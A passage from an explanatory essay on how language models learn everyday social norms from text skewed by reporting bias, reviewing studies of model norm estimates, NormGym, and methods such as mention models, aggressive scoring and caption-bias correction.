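In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, crying on a bus and playing cards in church. They used ratings from 555 Americans, who had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

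GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the true averages by a mean of 0.68 points. The researchers scored each of the 555 participants in the same way, by how far their own ratings were from the averages, and GPT-4.5 came closer than all of them. Of the three newer models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

The newer models' figures are based on estimates rounded to whole numbers, the only answers participants could give. With the same rounding, GPT-4.5 came closer than 99.6% of participants. Without rounding, the other three models came closer than 98.0% to 99.5% of participants, so the gap between the models is small either way.

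The comparison with people is less fair because the models had to predict an average, while participants only had to give their own opinion. Someone who sees nothing wrong with crying on a bus and honestly answers 9 counts as inaccurate if most people disagree. The two tasks differ even if, as Strimling and colleagues argue, people who rate a behaviour are largely reporting what they think the shared norm is.

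A 2026 preprint, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removes this difference. In it, 320 people estimated the norm for the same 555 scenarios, as the models did. The six models still clearly outperformed the average person. That is a more modest claim than outperforming nearly everyone, but the comparison is better. Many people gave extreme answers even when asked to estimate an average.

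### Where the models go wrong

The table below shows six of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 made its largest errors, with the other models' estimates for comparison.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.7 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Reading in church | 6.4 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
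| Reading in class | 7.9 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.6 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Drinking water at a job interview | 5.4 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 7.4 |

Some of these errors probably come from ambiguous wording. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people who rated reading in church were thinking of hymns and prayers, while the models treated it as ignoring the service. Reading in class is also ambiguous, since it could mean reading the set text or a novel under the desk. They also point out that mumbling sounds rude in general but may be the most considerate way to talk in a cinema.

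Their explanation for kissing is closer to reporting bias. They suggest that films and books show couples kissing in cinemas more often than it happens, and leave out how it annoys the people sitting behind them. This is plausible, but the models overrated drinking water at a job interview by about as much, and fiction is unlikely to exaggerate how often that happens.

All four models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60 across the 555 scenarios. This limits how much averaging their estimates can help. The average for kissing at the movies is still 2.4 points too high, because all four models were too high. Averaging works better for waving to a friend, where three of the models were close and the average is only 0.7 points too low.

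The six models in the 2026 preprint had the same problem. Averaging their estimates barely improved accuracy, whereas averaging people's estimates improved it greatly, because people's mistakes differed and tended to cancel out. Combining people's and models' estimates gave the most accurate results.

Models that learned from similarly skewed text would probably share errors, and more text of the same kind wouldn't remove them. But models could also share errors because they interpret ambiguous phrases alike or because their developers trained them in similar ways after pretraining. Neither study compared the errors with how often each behaviour appears in the training text.

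### What the accuracy implies about skewed text

GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings, so it is very unlikely that the skew in text prevents models from learning injunctive norms. A program that treated frequent mention as approval would presumably rate fighting in a bar above doing a jigsaw puzzle in one's own room, since people write about bar fights more. Such a program would have great difficulty matching the average ratings this closely.

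The scenarios also include combinations that writers can't have described often, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator. A model presumably has to apply what it has learned about elevators and puzzles in general to be accurate across so many combinations. This should help it with some of the rules that reports of violations never reveal.

The result doesn't show that the models can judge descriptive norms accurately, because the test didn't include questions about how often people kiss at the movies or fight in bars. The models could have learned the skewed frequencies and still scored well. Most of the behaviours were also mild, such as chewing gum and whistling, so the test provides little evidence about theft or violence, where the skew in news coverage is greatest.

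It is also unclear how much of the accuracy came from pretraining. Strimling and colleagues attribute it to statistical learning from language alone, but later training on people's preferences may have contributed too. When someone prefers the more tactful of two responses, that choice gives the model direct evidence of what people approve of, whether or not writers mention it.

There is some evidence that these later stages affect a model's answers about values. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used questions from established social surveys to compare Qwen2.5 models before and after instruction training. At four of five model sizes, the instruction-trained version leaned more toward kind and socially approved answers. The survey questions weren't about everyday manners, so this doesn't show that the same training made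 the models in Strimling and colleagues' study more accurate. A direct test would compare the same model before and after the later stages on the 555 scenarios.

### Beyond American norms

All the ratings so far came from Americans, who are probably better represented in the training text than most other people. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* used ratings of 150 scenarios from 90 societies. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, estimated the differences between societies to be less than half their actual size on average. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The average correlation between their estimates and the survey ratings ranged from 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match.

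The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. More generally, they were better at distinguishing societies when people's main objection to a behaviour was that it was vulgar. The paper suggests this may be because people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. If so, this is an effect of reporting bias on injunctive norms. Travel writers often warn visitors not to kiss in public in some countries, but few mention where it is acceptable to read a newspaper. However, the researchers didn't measure how much text there is about each behaviour, so the explanation is untested.

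In the survey, all four models estimated behaviours to be less acceptable than people rated them, by an average of 0.19 to 0.64 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. This gives no evidence that reading so much about violations made the models too tolerant of them.

The same survey could help to test models on descriptive norms. According to *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), some participants rated how common each behaviour was in each situation, with an average of 377 ratings per combination. Comparing these ratings with models' estimates would show whether the estimates match people's beliefs about what is common, but checking the accuracy of either would require observing how often people actually behave in these ways.

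### How people react to violations

Models seem to have more trouble predicting what happens after someone breaks a norm. For *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 short scenarios based on everyday situations from an existing dataset, such as a man wearing his brother's underwear. They asked 871 people what observers would do and should do about each violation. The observers were family and close friends, acquaintances, or strangers.

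Inaction made up 22% of the responses people predicted from observers who were family or close friends, 38% from acquaintances and 60% from strangers. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted gossip, confrontation or other punishment too often, though some did shift toward inaction when the observers were strangers. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models tended to move from gossip to telling the offender off, while people still preferred restraint.

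GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the acts about as wrong as people did, so these mistakes don't come simply from judging the violations too harshly. The models overestimated how actively others would enforce the injunctive norm.

Reporting bias could produce this error. People have little reason to write about walking past a man who dropped a wrapper, but they might write about a shouting match over it. Suppose strangers react to 40% of violations, and people are three times as likely to write about a violation when somebody reacts. The odds of a reaction are then 40:60 in life but 120:60 in text, so two thirds of written accounts would include one.

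Rai and colleagues suggest that the training text may contain too much moral outrage, that later training may reward decisive answers, and that safety policies may push models toward open condemnation. They tested only models that had been through the later stages of training, so they couldn't separate these explanations. Another possible cause is that models overestimate people's sense of duty. Wu and Shi found that their model attributed more duty and concern for others to a whistleblower than people did, though their measurements don't show why. A model that predicts people will act from duty might also predict that they will confront wrongdoers, even if its training text didn't contain too much outrage.

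The human answers are also expectations, and nobody checked them against what observers do. Rai and colleagues note that people often overestimate how much others enforce norms. If the participants did so, the models are further from real behaviour than from the human answers.

### Learning an unfamiliar norm by watching

The blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025) observes, in discussing Strimling and colleagues' results, that knowing a norm is different from being inclined to follow it. Knowing existing norms is also different from being able to learn a new one. A model's training data may contain thousands of opinions about talking in cinemas, but a newcomer to an office or a care home has to work out some local customs from what people do and what they object to.

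In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simple computer game set in places such as a café. The model controls a newcomer who must complete errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The other characters mostly follow a hidden norm, and anyone who breaks it gets a red X for one turn. The researchers made up 50 norms so that models couldn't rely on customs they had already read about. For example, one norm requires everyone to leave by the left door, and another forbids moving on odd-numbered turns.

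The newcomer has 200 turns to work out the norm, and the model states its belief about the norm after each turn. The model then starts new rounds with that belief, and in these rounds the shortest route to its goals would break the norm. To succeed, it must complete both parts of its errand without breaking the norm.

In the café where the models had a chance to learn the norm, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. Four smaller models almost always failed. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm.

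Human participants showed that the game is solvable. Fifty people tried two norms each, and the best performances on 25 of the norms averaged 88.0%. This figure is based on only the best of about four attempts at each norm, so it doesn't measure how well an average person would do.

The models' stated beliefs improved most after the game penalized their own moves, less after it penalized another character, and hardly at all after others complied. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that characters must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Other characters made 173 such moves without a penalty between turns 40 and 96, but the model kept its belief until the game penalized one of its own moves.

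Any one of those 173 moves should have been enough to reject the belief, because the game immediately penalizes every deliberate violation. But when a written text mentions no complaint, that is only weak evidence that an act was acceptable, because the writer may have left the complaint out.

The design of the test may explain part of the pattern. The prompt reported the model's own penalties in words, but other characters' penalties appeared only as a mark in the current picture. The model's written memory covered the last ten turns plus up to five older turns with penalties, so it kept violations longer than ordinary behaviour, which is itself a small reporting bias. But forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because moves that contradicted GPT-5.6 Sol's belief happened about three times a turn on average, so any ten-turn stretch would have included roughly 30 of them.

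A learner that ignores compliance would also tend to end up with too many rules, because people learn that something is allowed mostly by seeing others do it freely. Li, Zhang and colleagues did find that the hidden norm neither stated nor implied about 43% of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs. For example, after correctly working out how to queue, the model added rules that characters had to avoid certain areas around the queue.

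The models were better at telling a common habit from a rule. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other characters an irrelevant habit, such as using the same exit. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms but did worse on the other two. In one of those, it treated the characters' habit of pausing as evidence of rules about queuing and right of way. So it could usually tell a descriptive norm from an injunctive one when it saw both the behaviour and the penalties.

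Reporting bias might explain why models in NormGym overlook other characters' compliance, since a model trained mostly on accounts of broken rules might learn to look for rules only when someone breaks them. No study has shown this, and NormGym doesn't test what models learn from text. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on some of the norms and raised its success rate on unfamiliar ones from zero to 13.7% at best, but its beliefs still hardly changed when it watched others. The other characters' compliance was in plain view throughout, so recording more ordinary behaviour would not alone have solved the problem in this game.

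## Can a learner work out what writers left unsaid?

Readers can infer that John paid for his shopping when a writer doesn't mention it, but only because they already know how shopping works. A program that doesn't yet know this has to learn it from text whose writers leave it out. Some researchers have tried to solve this by giving the program a theory of what writers omit. Others have it look for sentences that reveal what is normal by mentioning something unusual.

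### Modelling what writers mention

*Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions* (Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a news report on an American football game. The report says that Kansas City was playing away and that Denver won. It doesn't say that Kansas City lost or that Denver was at home, because readers can infer both. Another report describes Ahmed Said Khadr as "an Egyptian-born Canadian". The writer had to mention his citizenship because readers who knew only his birthplace would have assumed he was Egyptian.

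Sorower and colleagues turned these two habits into a mention model, a set of rules that connect facts about the world to statements in a text. For birthplace and citizenship, the rules are roughly as follows:

1. If the text mentions a fact, the fact is true.
2. If a fact is true, the text mentions it.
3. If a person was born in a country, that person is a citizen of it.
4. If the text mentions a person's birthplace, and the person is a citizen of the same country, the text doesn't mention the citizenship.
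5. If the text mentions a person's birthplace, and the person is a citizen of a different country, the text does mention the citizenship.

Texts obviously don't mention every true fact, and the rule that they do contradicts the rule that they leave out what readers can infer. Sorower and colleagues therefore gave each rule a weight, using a framework called Markov logic. The probability of any possible combination of facts and mentions is proportional to

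exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies)

A combination that breaks a rule with a weight of 2 is about 7.4 (e²) times less probable than an otherwise identical one that satisfies it. A rule with a weight near zero has almost no effect.

The rule about exceptions lets the program learn from what writers leave out. If an article says that a woman was born in Egypt and doesn't mention her citizenship, she is probably Egyptian, because the writer would have mentioned any other citizenship.

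The researchers wrote the templates for the rules about mentioning, but the program had to learn the factual rules, such as the one linking birthplace to citizenship. It first tried many combinations of facts and kept those with the most support in what the text stated. It then had to set the weights, which was circular because it needed the unstated facts to learn the rules and the rules to infer those facts.

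Expectation maximization (EM) is a standard way to learn weights when some facts are unstated. It starts with provisional weights and alternates between two steps until the weights stop changing. The expectation step uses the current weights to estimate how probable each unstated fact is. The maximization step then adjusts the weights to best fit both those estimates and the stated facts. EM doesn't guarantee the best solution, because it can stop at weights that are only better than similar ones.

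Sorower and colleagues tested how much missing information the method could handle by inventing news reports about real football games from a database. Each report mentioned at least one fact about the result and one about which team was at home, and left out each of the other facts with a fixed probability. When that probability was 97%, the reports contained 42% of the facts, and none of the 235 games used for training had a complete record. Given equally sparse reports of new games, the program got 85% of the individual facts right and fully reconstructed 41% of the games, whereas without inference it would have completed none.

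A few complete records made a big difference. When about 20 of the 235 training games were complete, the program reconstructed 87% of the same sparsely reported games. With no complete games, it learned some rules that weren't quite true, including one that the home team always wins. Sorower and colleagues consider this rule reasonable if suitably weighted, since home teams do win more often. But it shows how a learner with little complete information can turn a tendency into a rule.

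### Football, citizenship and hijacked ships

The invented reports followed the habits that the mention model assumes, so Sorower and colleagues also tested the model on real news. They compared it with a version that used EM but treated omitted facts as missing at random. On 55 football games from the 2010 season, the mention model reconstructed every game that a program with the correct rules could have reconstructed, while the missing-at-random version reconstructed half of those.

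Sorower and colleagues also checked whether sports writers avoid stating both facts when readers can infer one from the other. If a writer mentioned the winner and the loser independently and with the same probability *p*, exactly one of them would appear with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. In the 56 training games, writers mentioned exactly one of the winner and loser 57% of the time, and exactly one of the home and away teams 59% of the time. They take this as clear evidence against random omission, but the excess over 50% is only four or five games, which could easily be due to chance.

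The evidence from other subjects is stronger. In 182 news articles, researchers found 583 mentions of a person's citizenship but only 25 of a birthplace, and just six cases where an article gave both. When the birthplace was missing, the mention model assigned a probability of 1.000 to the answer the researchers counted as correct, compared with 0.565 for the missing-at-random version. When the citizenship was missing, the probabilities were 1.000 and 0.969.

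The third test used 41 stories about ships hijacked by Somali pirates. Sixteen stories gave both the owner's country and the country whose flag the ship flew, and in 14 of those the countries differed. A learner who used only these 16 stories would conclude that 88% of the ships flew a foreign flag. The other 25 stories gave only one country. If reporters left out the second country because it was the same, only 14 of the 41 ships, or 34%, flew a foreign flag. The mention model again assigned a probability of 1.000, in this case to the two countries being the same. The missing-at-random version assigned this a probability of 0.459 when the owner's country was missing and 0.519 when the flag was missing.

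That confidence is hard to justify. Some reporters may have mentioned only the flag because they didn't know who owned the ship, and shipowners often register their vessels abroad. Some Canadian citizens were born elsewhere, and an article about a court case may have no reason to say so. Sorower and colleagues don't report checking the missing facts against outside records, so these two tests mainly show that the program learned to treat omissions as the theory predicts.

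The method also takes a lot of computation. Sorower and colleagues point out that a story about a ship's release needn't mention that pirates captured it. But the hijacking stories involve more than ten such kinds of fact, and the researchers' program had a running time that grew exponentially with the number of related kinds. The program also couldn't reason about the order of events. A restaurant visit, which involves ordering, eating, paying and tipping, would cause the same difficulties.

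### Counting silence as agreement

Doppa, Sorower and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Rules from Incomplete Examples via Implicit Mention Models*, apply the same idea more simply. They do without an explicit model of writers and change only how the program counts evidence. They compare two ways of scoring a rule. Conservative scoring uses only the cases in which the text states whether the rule held. Aggressive scoring counts a case as consistent with the rule unless the text contradicts it. For the rule that a ship flies its owner's flag, conservative scoring of the hijacking stories gives 2 out of 16, or 12.5%. Aggressive scoring of all the stories gives 27 out of 41, or 66%.

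According to Sorower and colleagues, Michael and Valiant had already used this kind of counting in work published in 2008 and 2009. They were looking for rules without exceptions. Sorower and colleagues think the approach has trouble with rules that hold only somewhat more often than not. This matters for descriptive norms, because "most people tip" is such a rule in many places.

For a norm, conservative scoring gives the distorted odds from the restaurant chain example, where 200 of the 299 mentions of payment were about unpaid meals. Aggressive scoring also includes accounts that don't mention payment and counts those meals as paid. Suppose people wrote 20,000 accounts of meals at the chain, mostly about the food, and 200 said the diner left without paying. Counting the rest as paid gives 200 / 20,000, or 1%, which is the true rate.

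But suppose there were only 5,000 accounts, including the same 200 about unpaid meals. The estimate would then be 4%, four times too high. The 20,000 accounts covered a fifth of both the paid and the unpaid meals. The 5,000 cover a fifth of the unpaid meals but less than a twentieth of the paid ones, because people wrote about some meals only because nobody paid. Silence is still worth counting, since 4% is much better than the 67% from conservative scoring. But a learner with only the text couldn't tell this chain from one where 4% of meals really went unpaid. Counting silence would hardly help with police reports, where every account exists because something went wrong.

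Doppa and colleagues take the set of cases as given, so their analysis leaves out this problem. It does identify another one. They prove that aggressive scoring makes rules look more reliable than they are, unless writers mention every violation. In the terms used here:

estimated violation rate = true violation rate × probability that an account of a violation mentions it

If half of the diners who left without paying wrote about the meal but didn't mention the bill, the 20,000 accounts would contain only 100 admissions, and the estimate would fall to 0.5%. This error is especially likely with norms because people who break rules often have a reason to hide it, whereas a reporter has no reason to hide where Khadr was born. The theory assumes that writers mention exceptions to avoid misleading their readers, but a diner who skipped the bill may want to mislead them.

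Doppa and colleagues also prove that aggressive scoring ranks rules correctly by reliability even when the percentages are wrong. Their proof assumes that writers are equally likely to mention a violation of any rule. This seems doubtful, since murders received so many more news stories than thefts. If people break one rule 2% of the time and writers mention half of those violations, that rule will seem more reliable than one that people break 1.5% of the time and whose violations writers always mention.

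A learner can't, in general, tell from the data which scoring method to use. When facts are missing at random, conservative scoring is correct and aggressive scoring is too generous, but when writers omit the predictable, conservative scoring is too harsh. Doppa and colleagues note that no statistical test can distinguish the two situations in general, so someone has to assume in advance how the writers behave. They tested their approach on filling in missing facts, using data from text and other sources, and report that it compared well with a standard method that ignores the bias.

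### Sentences that reveal what is normal

When IBM's Watson program competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it had to name the anatomical oddity of the American gymnast George Eyser. Watson answered "a leg", but the oddity was that Eyser was missing a leg. The head of the project explained that the computer wouldn't have had the information that a missing leg is odd. Gordon (2014) tells this story in *Inferential Commonsense Knowledge from Text*, a thesis on extracting such knowledge from sentences whose writers take it for granted.

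Someone who says "Both my legs hurt" is complaining about pain. She only presupposes that she has two legs, meaning that she takes it for granted and expects listeners to do the same. Gordon's program, Lore, uses phrases like "both my legs" and "my other leg" to learn that a person may have two legs. If enough people use such phrases, Lore strengthens the claim to cover all or most people. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that presuppositions can also reveal how people behave. Someone who says "I forgot the money to buy groceries" presupposes that people use money to buy things, even though no purchase took place.

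Presuppositions don't remove all the bias. People can identify something by an ordinary property, as in "the man I met yesterday", but Gordon and Van Durme point out that "plane that crashed" is still more common than "plane that landed".

They also suggest using implicit denials. "The tree had no branches" would be strange to say if trees didn't usually have any. A program can conclude less from "Molly handed me a blue pencil", only that pencils probably aren't always blue. The method could even backfire for norms. A program that treated every plain statement as a sign of something unusual would take "he paid the cashier" as evidence that people often don't pay. Some of Kravtchenko and Demberg's readers seem to have made that inference about John.

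### Expectations that didn't come true

Writers who report a disconfirmed expectation reveal what normally happens by saying that it did not. Gordon and Schubert (2011), in *Discovering Commonsense Entailment Rules Implicit in Sentences*, built a program to collect such statements using eight hand-written grammatical patterns, centred on phrases such as "but didn't" and "hoping to". The program removed unnecessary details from each match, replaced names with general terms and rewrote the sentence as an if-then rule. For disconfirmed expectations, it also reversed the outcome. One sentence described a ship that raised its anchor and ran out its guns but did not fire. The program produced the rule that if a ship does those things, it may fire a shot.

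This method can turn a report of a norm violation into evidence that people follow the norm. For example, "They finished their meal but didn't pay" would become "If people finish their meal, they may pay." A program that only counted events would record the sentence as another unpaid meal.

The word "but" has other uses. "He is very clever but eccentric" contrasts a good quality with a bad one, and reversing it would give the rule that clever men tend not to be eccentric. Gordon and Schubert had the program look up whether each word was positive or negative, and keep the original meaning when the two differed. It treated "She was poor but proud" as a disconfirmed expectation and produced the rule that if a woman is poor, she may not be proud. This rule fairly describes what the writer expected, but writers' expectations can be wrong or prejudiced.

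Gordon and Schubert tested the program on personal stories from blogs and sampled 100 of the resulting rules. Two judges rated how much they agreed that each rule was a clear, plausible and useful generalization, from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). Their averages were 1.84 and 2.45, and the correlation between their ratings was only 0.55. Both judges liked the rule that if someone doesn't like a particular store, they may not keep going to it. A worse rule was that if a girl sits down in a common room, she may hope to avoid pointless conversations. The paper doesn't give the total number of rules the program found.

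All the rules use the word "may", which makes them easy to agree with. A judge could accept that a ship with its guns out may fire without thinking that most such ships do. Counting how often a pair of clauses recurs wouldn't show how often the rule holds either. Gordon and Schubert say a program is unlikely to find the same pair many times, because few people write that someone went up to a door but didn't knock.

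### Learning frequencies from complaints

A sentence such as "Bob hasn't slept in two days" does contain information about frequency. It suggests that two days is an unusually long gap, and nobody would bother to say that Bob hadn't slept in two hours. Gordon and Schubert (2012) used this idea in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*. They searched a large collection of books, news, blogs and encyclopedia articles for three kinds of phrase:

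- Complaints or surprise about a gap, such as "hasn't slept in two days", suggest that people usually do something at least that often.
- References to the last or next occasion, such as "she'll go to the dentist next month", suggest that they do it at most about that often.
- Explicit frequencies, such as "every week" or "his daily bread", state how often it happens.

Explicit statements are less reliable than they might seem, because people often use them for surprising facts, as in a report that students and security forces were clashing almost daily. People also exaggerate, so if some writers claimed not to have slept for days and others for years, the program would generally choose days.

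The program first decided whether people do an activity regularly, then assigned it to one of five categories, from hourly to yearly. Two judges rated 200 of the results on the same kind of five-point scale. Their averages were 2.45 and 2.46, between "lean towards agreement" and "unsure". A simple alternative that labelled every activity "daily" scored worse, at 3.06 and 3.51 on a sample of 100. That sample included activities the program would have rejected as irregular, so part of the program's advantage came from leaving those out. The program also rejected too many activities, since the researchers judged that 30 of 100 it had marked as irregular could reasonably count as regular. They released a collection of 10,000 labelled activities.

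The same approach might work for some norms. "He hasn't paid his rent in three months" reports a violation but also suggests that tenants normally pay at least every few months. It doesn't show what share of tenants pay on time. The program's claims apply only to people who do the activity regularly, so "a person who drives taxis does so daily" doesn't indicate how many people drive taxis.

### A test on language models

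Gordon and Schubert had difficulty finding repeated clauses, but this might be less of a problem for a language model, which can generalize from similar sentences. Shwartz and Choi tested this with a set of questions called COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives). Each question describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. In one, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the model has to choose whether she loses her appetite or pours milk into the bowl.

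For each answer, Shwartz and Choi wrote several sentences, such as "As a result, she lost her appetite," and the model's choice was the answer with the sentence it rated most probable. In a second version, they added disconfirmed expectations, such as "But surprisingly she did not lose her appetite." A model that understood these should rate them as more probable for the right answer than for the wrong one, because it isn't surprising for a girl not to pour milk on a bug.

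Adding them lowered the accuracy of four of the five models. GPT fell from 59% to 56% and the smaller version of XLNet from 55% to 49%. The larger XLNet and the largest GPT-2 each lost one percentage point, and the smallest GPT-2 gained one. Shwartz and Choi found that the models often ignored the word "not". In one example, the model rated it plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, his eyes did not water. It had apparently associated onions with watering eyes without taking into account that the cook had none to cut, so his dry eyes were unsurprising.

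Most of the changes were small, and all five models dated from 2018 or 2019. None did much better than the 55% they would have scored by always choosing the more common answer, so they were poorly suited to testing whether disconfirmed expectations are informative. The result also doesn't show whether a model benefits from seeing such sentences in its training text, because Shwartz and Choi used them only when asking the questions.

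### What people leave out of captions

Pictures make it easier to separate what is there from what people mention. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) wanted to train a program to recognize objects from ordinary captions. A program trained only to predict captions will also learn to omit what people leave out, such as a bicycle in the background or the yellowness of bananas.

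They therefore split the prediction into two parts. One part of the program estimates whether something is in the picture, and the other estimates whether people would mention it if it were:

P(mentioned) = P(mentioned | present) × P(present) + P(mentioned | absent) × P(absent)

The program saw only pictures and captions during training, so it never learned directly which objects were present. If a picture clearly contained a bicycle but the caption didn't mention one, the program could give the bicycle a high probability of being present and a low probability of being mentioned.

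Misra and colleagues trained it on about 80,000 pictures and tested it on 73 kinds of object, for which other people had labelled every example. They measured average precision, which is higher when a program ranks pictures with an object above pictures without it, up to a maximum of 100. The new program scored 66.8, compared with 63.7 for one that only predicted captions and 76.3 for one trained on the complete labels, so the correction closed about a quarter of the gap. Most of that improvement may not have come from separating presence from mention, because the new program's predictions of what people would mention scored 66.5 on the same test.

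On photographs from Flickr, the new program raised the score for predicting users' tags from 5.7 to 11.2. But the tags were also the standard for judging its answers, so the higher score shows that the program got better at predicting what people mention, and is little evidence that it could recognize what was in the photographs.

They also found that most of the improvement disappeared when the program used the same mention probabilities for an object in every picture. People are more likely to mention a fence when it separates them from a bear than when it surrounds a football pitch. If mention probabilities for conduct depend on context as much, correcting text with a single adjustment for "not paying" would be wrong for many of the situations in which people don't pay.

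Captions are an easier problem than accounts of conduct. The bias was much smaller, since people mentioned even the most neglected object about half the time it appeared. More importantly, the picture still shows the bicycle when nobody mentions it, so the program has some evidence of what the caption left out. A written account of a meal contains no such record of whether the diner paid.

### From facts to norms

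None of these researchers tested whether their methods recover a social norm. Sorower, Doppa and their respective colleagues filled in missing facts, Gordon and Schubert collected knowledge about everyday events, and Misra and colleagues identified what is in a picture. Their results are a reason to try the methods on norms, but the restaurant example suggests that descriptive norms would be harder to recover, because a violation can affect whether anyone writes an account at all.

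Injunctive norms may suit these methods better, because writers often leave out disapproval for the same reason they leave out payments. Suppose 150 of the 200 accounts of unpaid meals express disapproval, five express approval and 45 do neither. A learner that ignored unstated disapproval might conclude that a quarter of the writers didn't mind. Counting silence as disapproval raises the share who disapprove to 97.5%, which is probably closer to the truth, since hardly anyone thinks it's acceptable to leave without paying.

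The same assumption could be badly wrong about a disputed custom. Suppose 200 writers each describe a diner who left no tip. Sixty disapprove, 20 approve, and 120 give no opinion. Counting silence as disapproval gives a disapproval rate of 90%. But if only half of the silent writers disapproved, the correct rate is 60%. To interpret the silence correctly, the learner would already need to know how widely people accept the rule.

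## Does adding accounts of ordinary conduct help?

Another way to correct reporting bias is to add the accounts that people didn't write. In the restaurant example, people mentioned 200 unpaid meals and 99 paid ones, although diners had paid for 99% of the 100,000 meals. Adding 19,701 accounts of paid meals would lower the unpaid share to 1%, the true rate. But nobody could pick that number without already knowing that rate. With 2,000 extra accounts the share would still be 8.7%, and with 100,000 it would fall to 0.2%.

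Adding accounts can therefore overcorrect reporting bias as well as reduce it. To show a reduction, a researcher has to compare what people mention with what they could have mentioned. Kamath and colleagues did this for image captions. The other projects described here had different aims, such as teaching machines to behave acceptably, and the researchers didn't measure whether their work affected reporting bias.

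### Asking people to describe the routine

People will describe an ordinary shopping trip if asked. Scheherazade, a story-writing program from 2013, relied on such accounts of ordinary activities, collected from many people online. The program grouped sentences that described the same event in different words, then arranged the events in a plot graph, which maps how the activity normally goes. It used the graph to compose new stories.

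Riedl and Harrison (2016) put these graphs to another use in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*. They thought a machine able to understand stories could learn the values a culture takes for granted. According to an Innovation Toronto article of the same title, their system, Quixote, turns a plot graph into rewards and punishments for a program that learns by trial and error. The program earns rewards for acting like the story's protagonist, but not for acting randomly or like the antagonist.

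Suppose such a program has to fetch a bag of rice from a shop and earns points only for speed. It will learn to walk out without paying, because queuing takes time. If it also earns points for each step in the plot graph, queuing and paying become worthwhile. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) write in *Learning Norms from Stories* that this work showed programs could learn to avoid violating norms whenever possible. Riedl and Harrison called their own work preliminary. It also tested a program's behavior, so a program could pass without any estimate of how many shoppers pay.

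Asking people to describe a typical meal out greatly increases the mention probability of compliance, since nearly all of them will presumably include paying. But it also lowers the mention probability of violations, perhaps to zero. If 1,000 people described a typical meal at the restaurant chain, a learner might conclude that nobody leaves without paying. An estimate of 0% is much closer to the true 1% than the 67% in unprompted text, but the learner would reach the same estimate for a chain where 10% of meals go unpaid.

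Asking about a particular occasion would avoid this. If 1,000 randomly chosen diners from each chain described their most recent meal there, about 10 from the first chain and 100 from the second would have left without paying. Some of those who hadn't paid would lie about it, though, and most of the accounts would be very dull.

Accounts that people write on request are also less likely to suggest that ordinary conduct is unusual. Readers of an unprompted "he paid the cashier" may suspect that he doesn't usually pay, but they have no reason to suspect this if they know that the writer had to list every step. It would therefore make sense for a developer who adds such accounts to a model's training text to include the request.

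Asking for a story is different from asking for the usual steps, because a story needs something worth telling. ROCStories is a 2016 collection of stories about everyday situations. In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) found it generally less controversial than forums and advice columns, and printed five sentences chosen from it at random. In one, a woman puts on slippers to protect her feet from a child's toys. In another, a husband surprises his wife with plane tickets on her birthday. None of the five involves a crime, but surprise plane tickets are an unusual birthday present. Five sentences can't show how common such events are in the whole collection, especially since Forbes and colleagues had selected sentences likely to mention two people.

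### Writing down the rules

Accounts of routine acts show what people do, but not whether anyone would mind if they did something else. To collect rules of conduct directly, Forbes and colleagues showed online workers one-sentence situations, such as someone wanting to call the police on a neighbour, and asked for one to five "rules of thumb" that each situation brought to mind. The workers wrote 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations from four sources.

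| Source | Situations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| r/confessions, a Reddit forum for personal stories | 32,000 | 31% |
| r/AmITheAsshole | 30,000 | 29% |
| ROCStories | 30,000 | 29% |
| *Dear Abby*, an advice column | 12,000 | 12% |

About 71% of the situations came from places where people confess, complain or ask for advice. Lourie and colleagues had already collected the posts from r/AmITheAsshole for *Scruples*. Forbes and colleagues used only the titles of the posts and columns, so workers saw "not wanting to do household chores" without the rest of the post or column.

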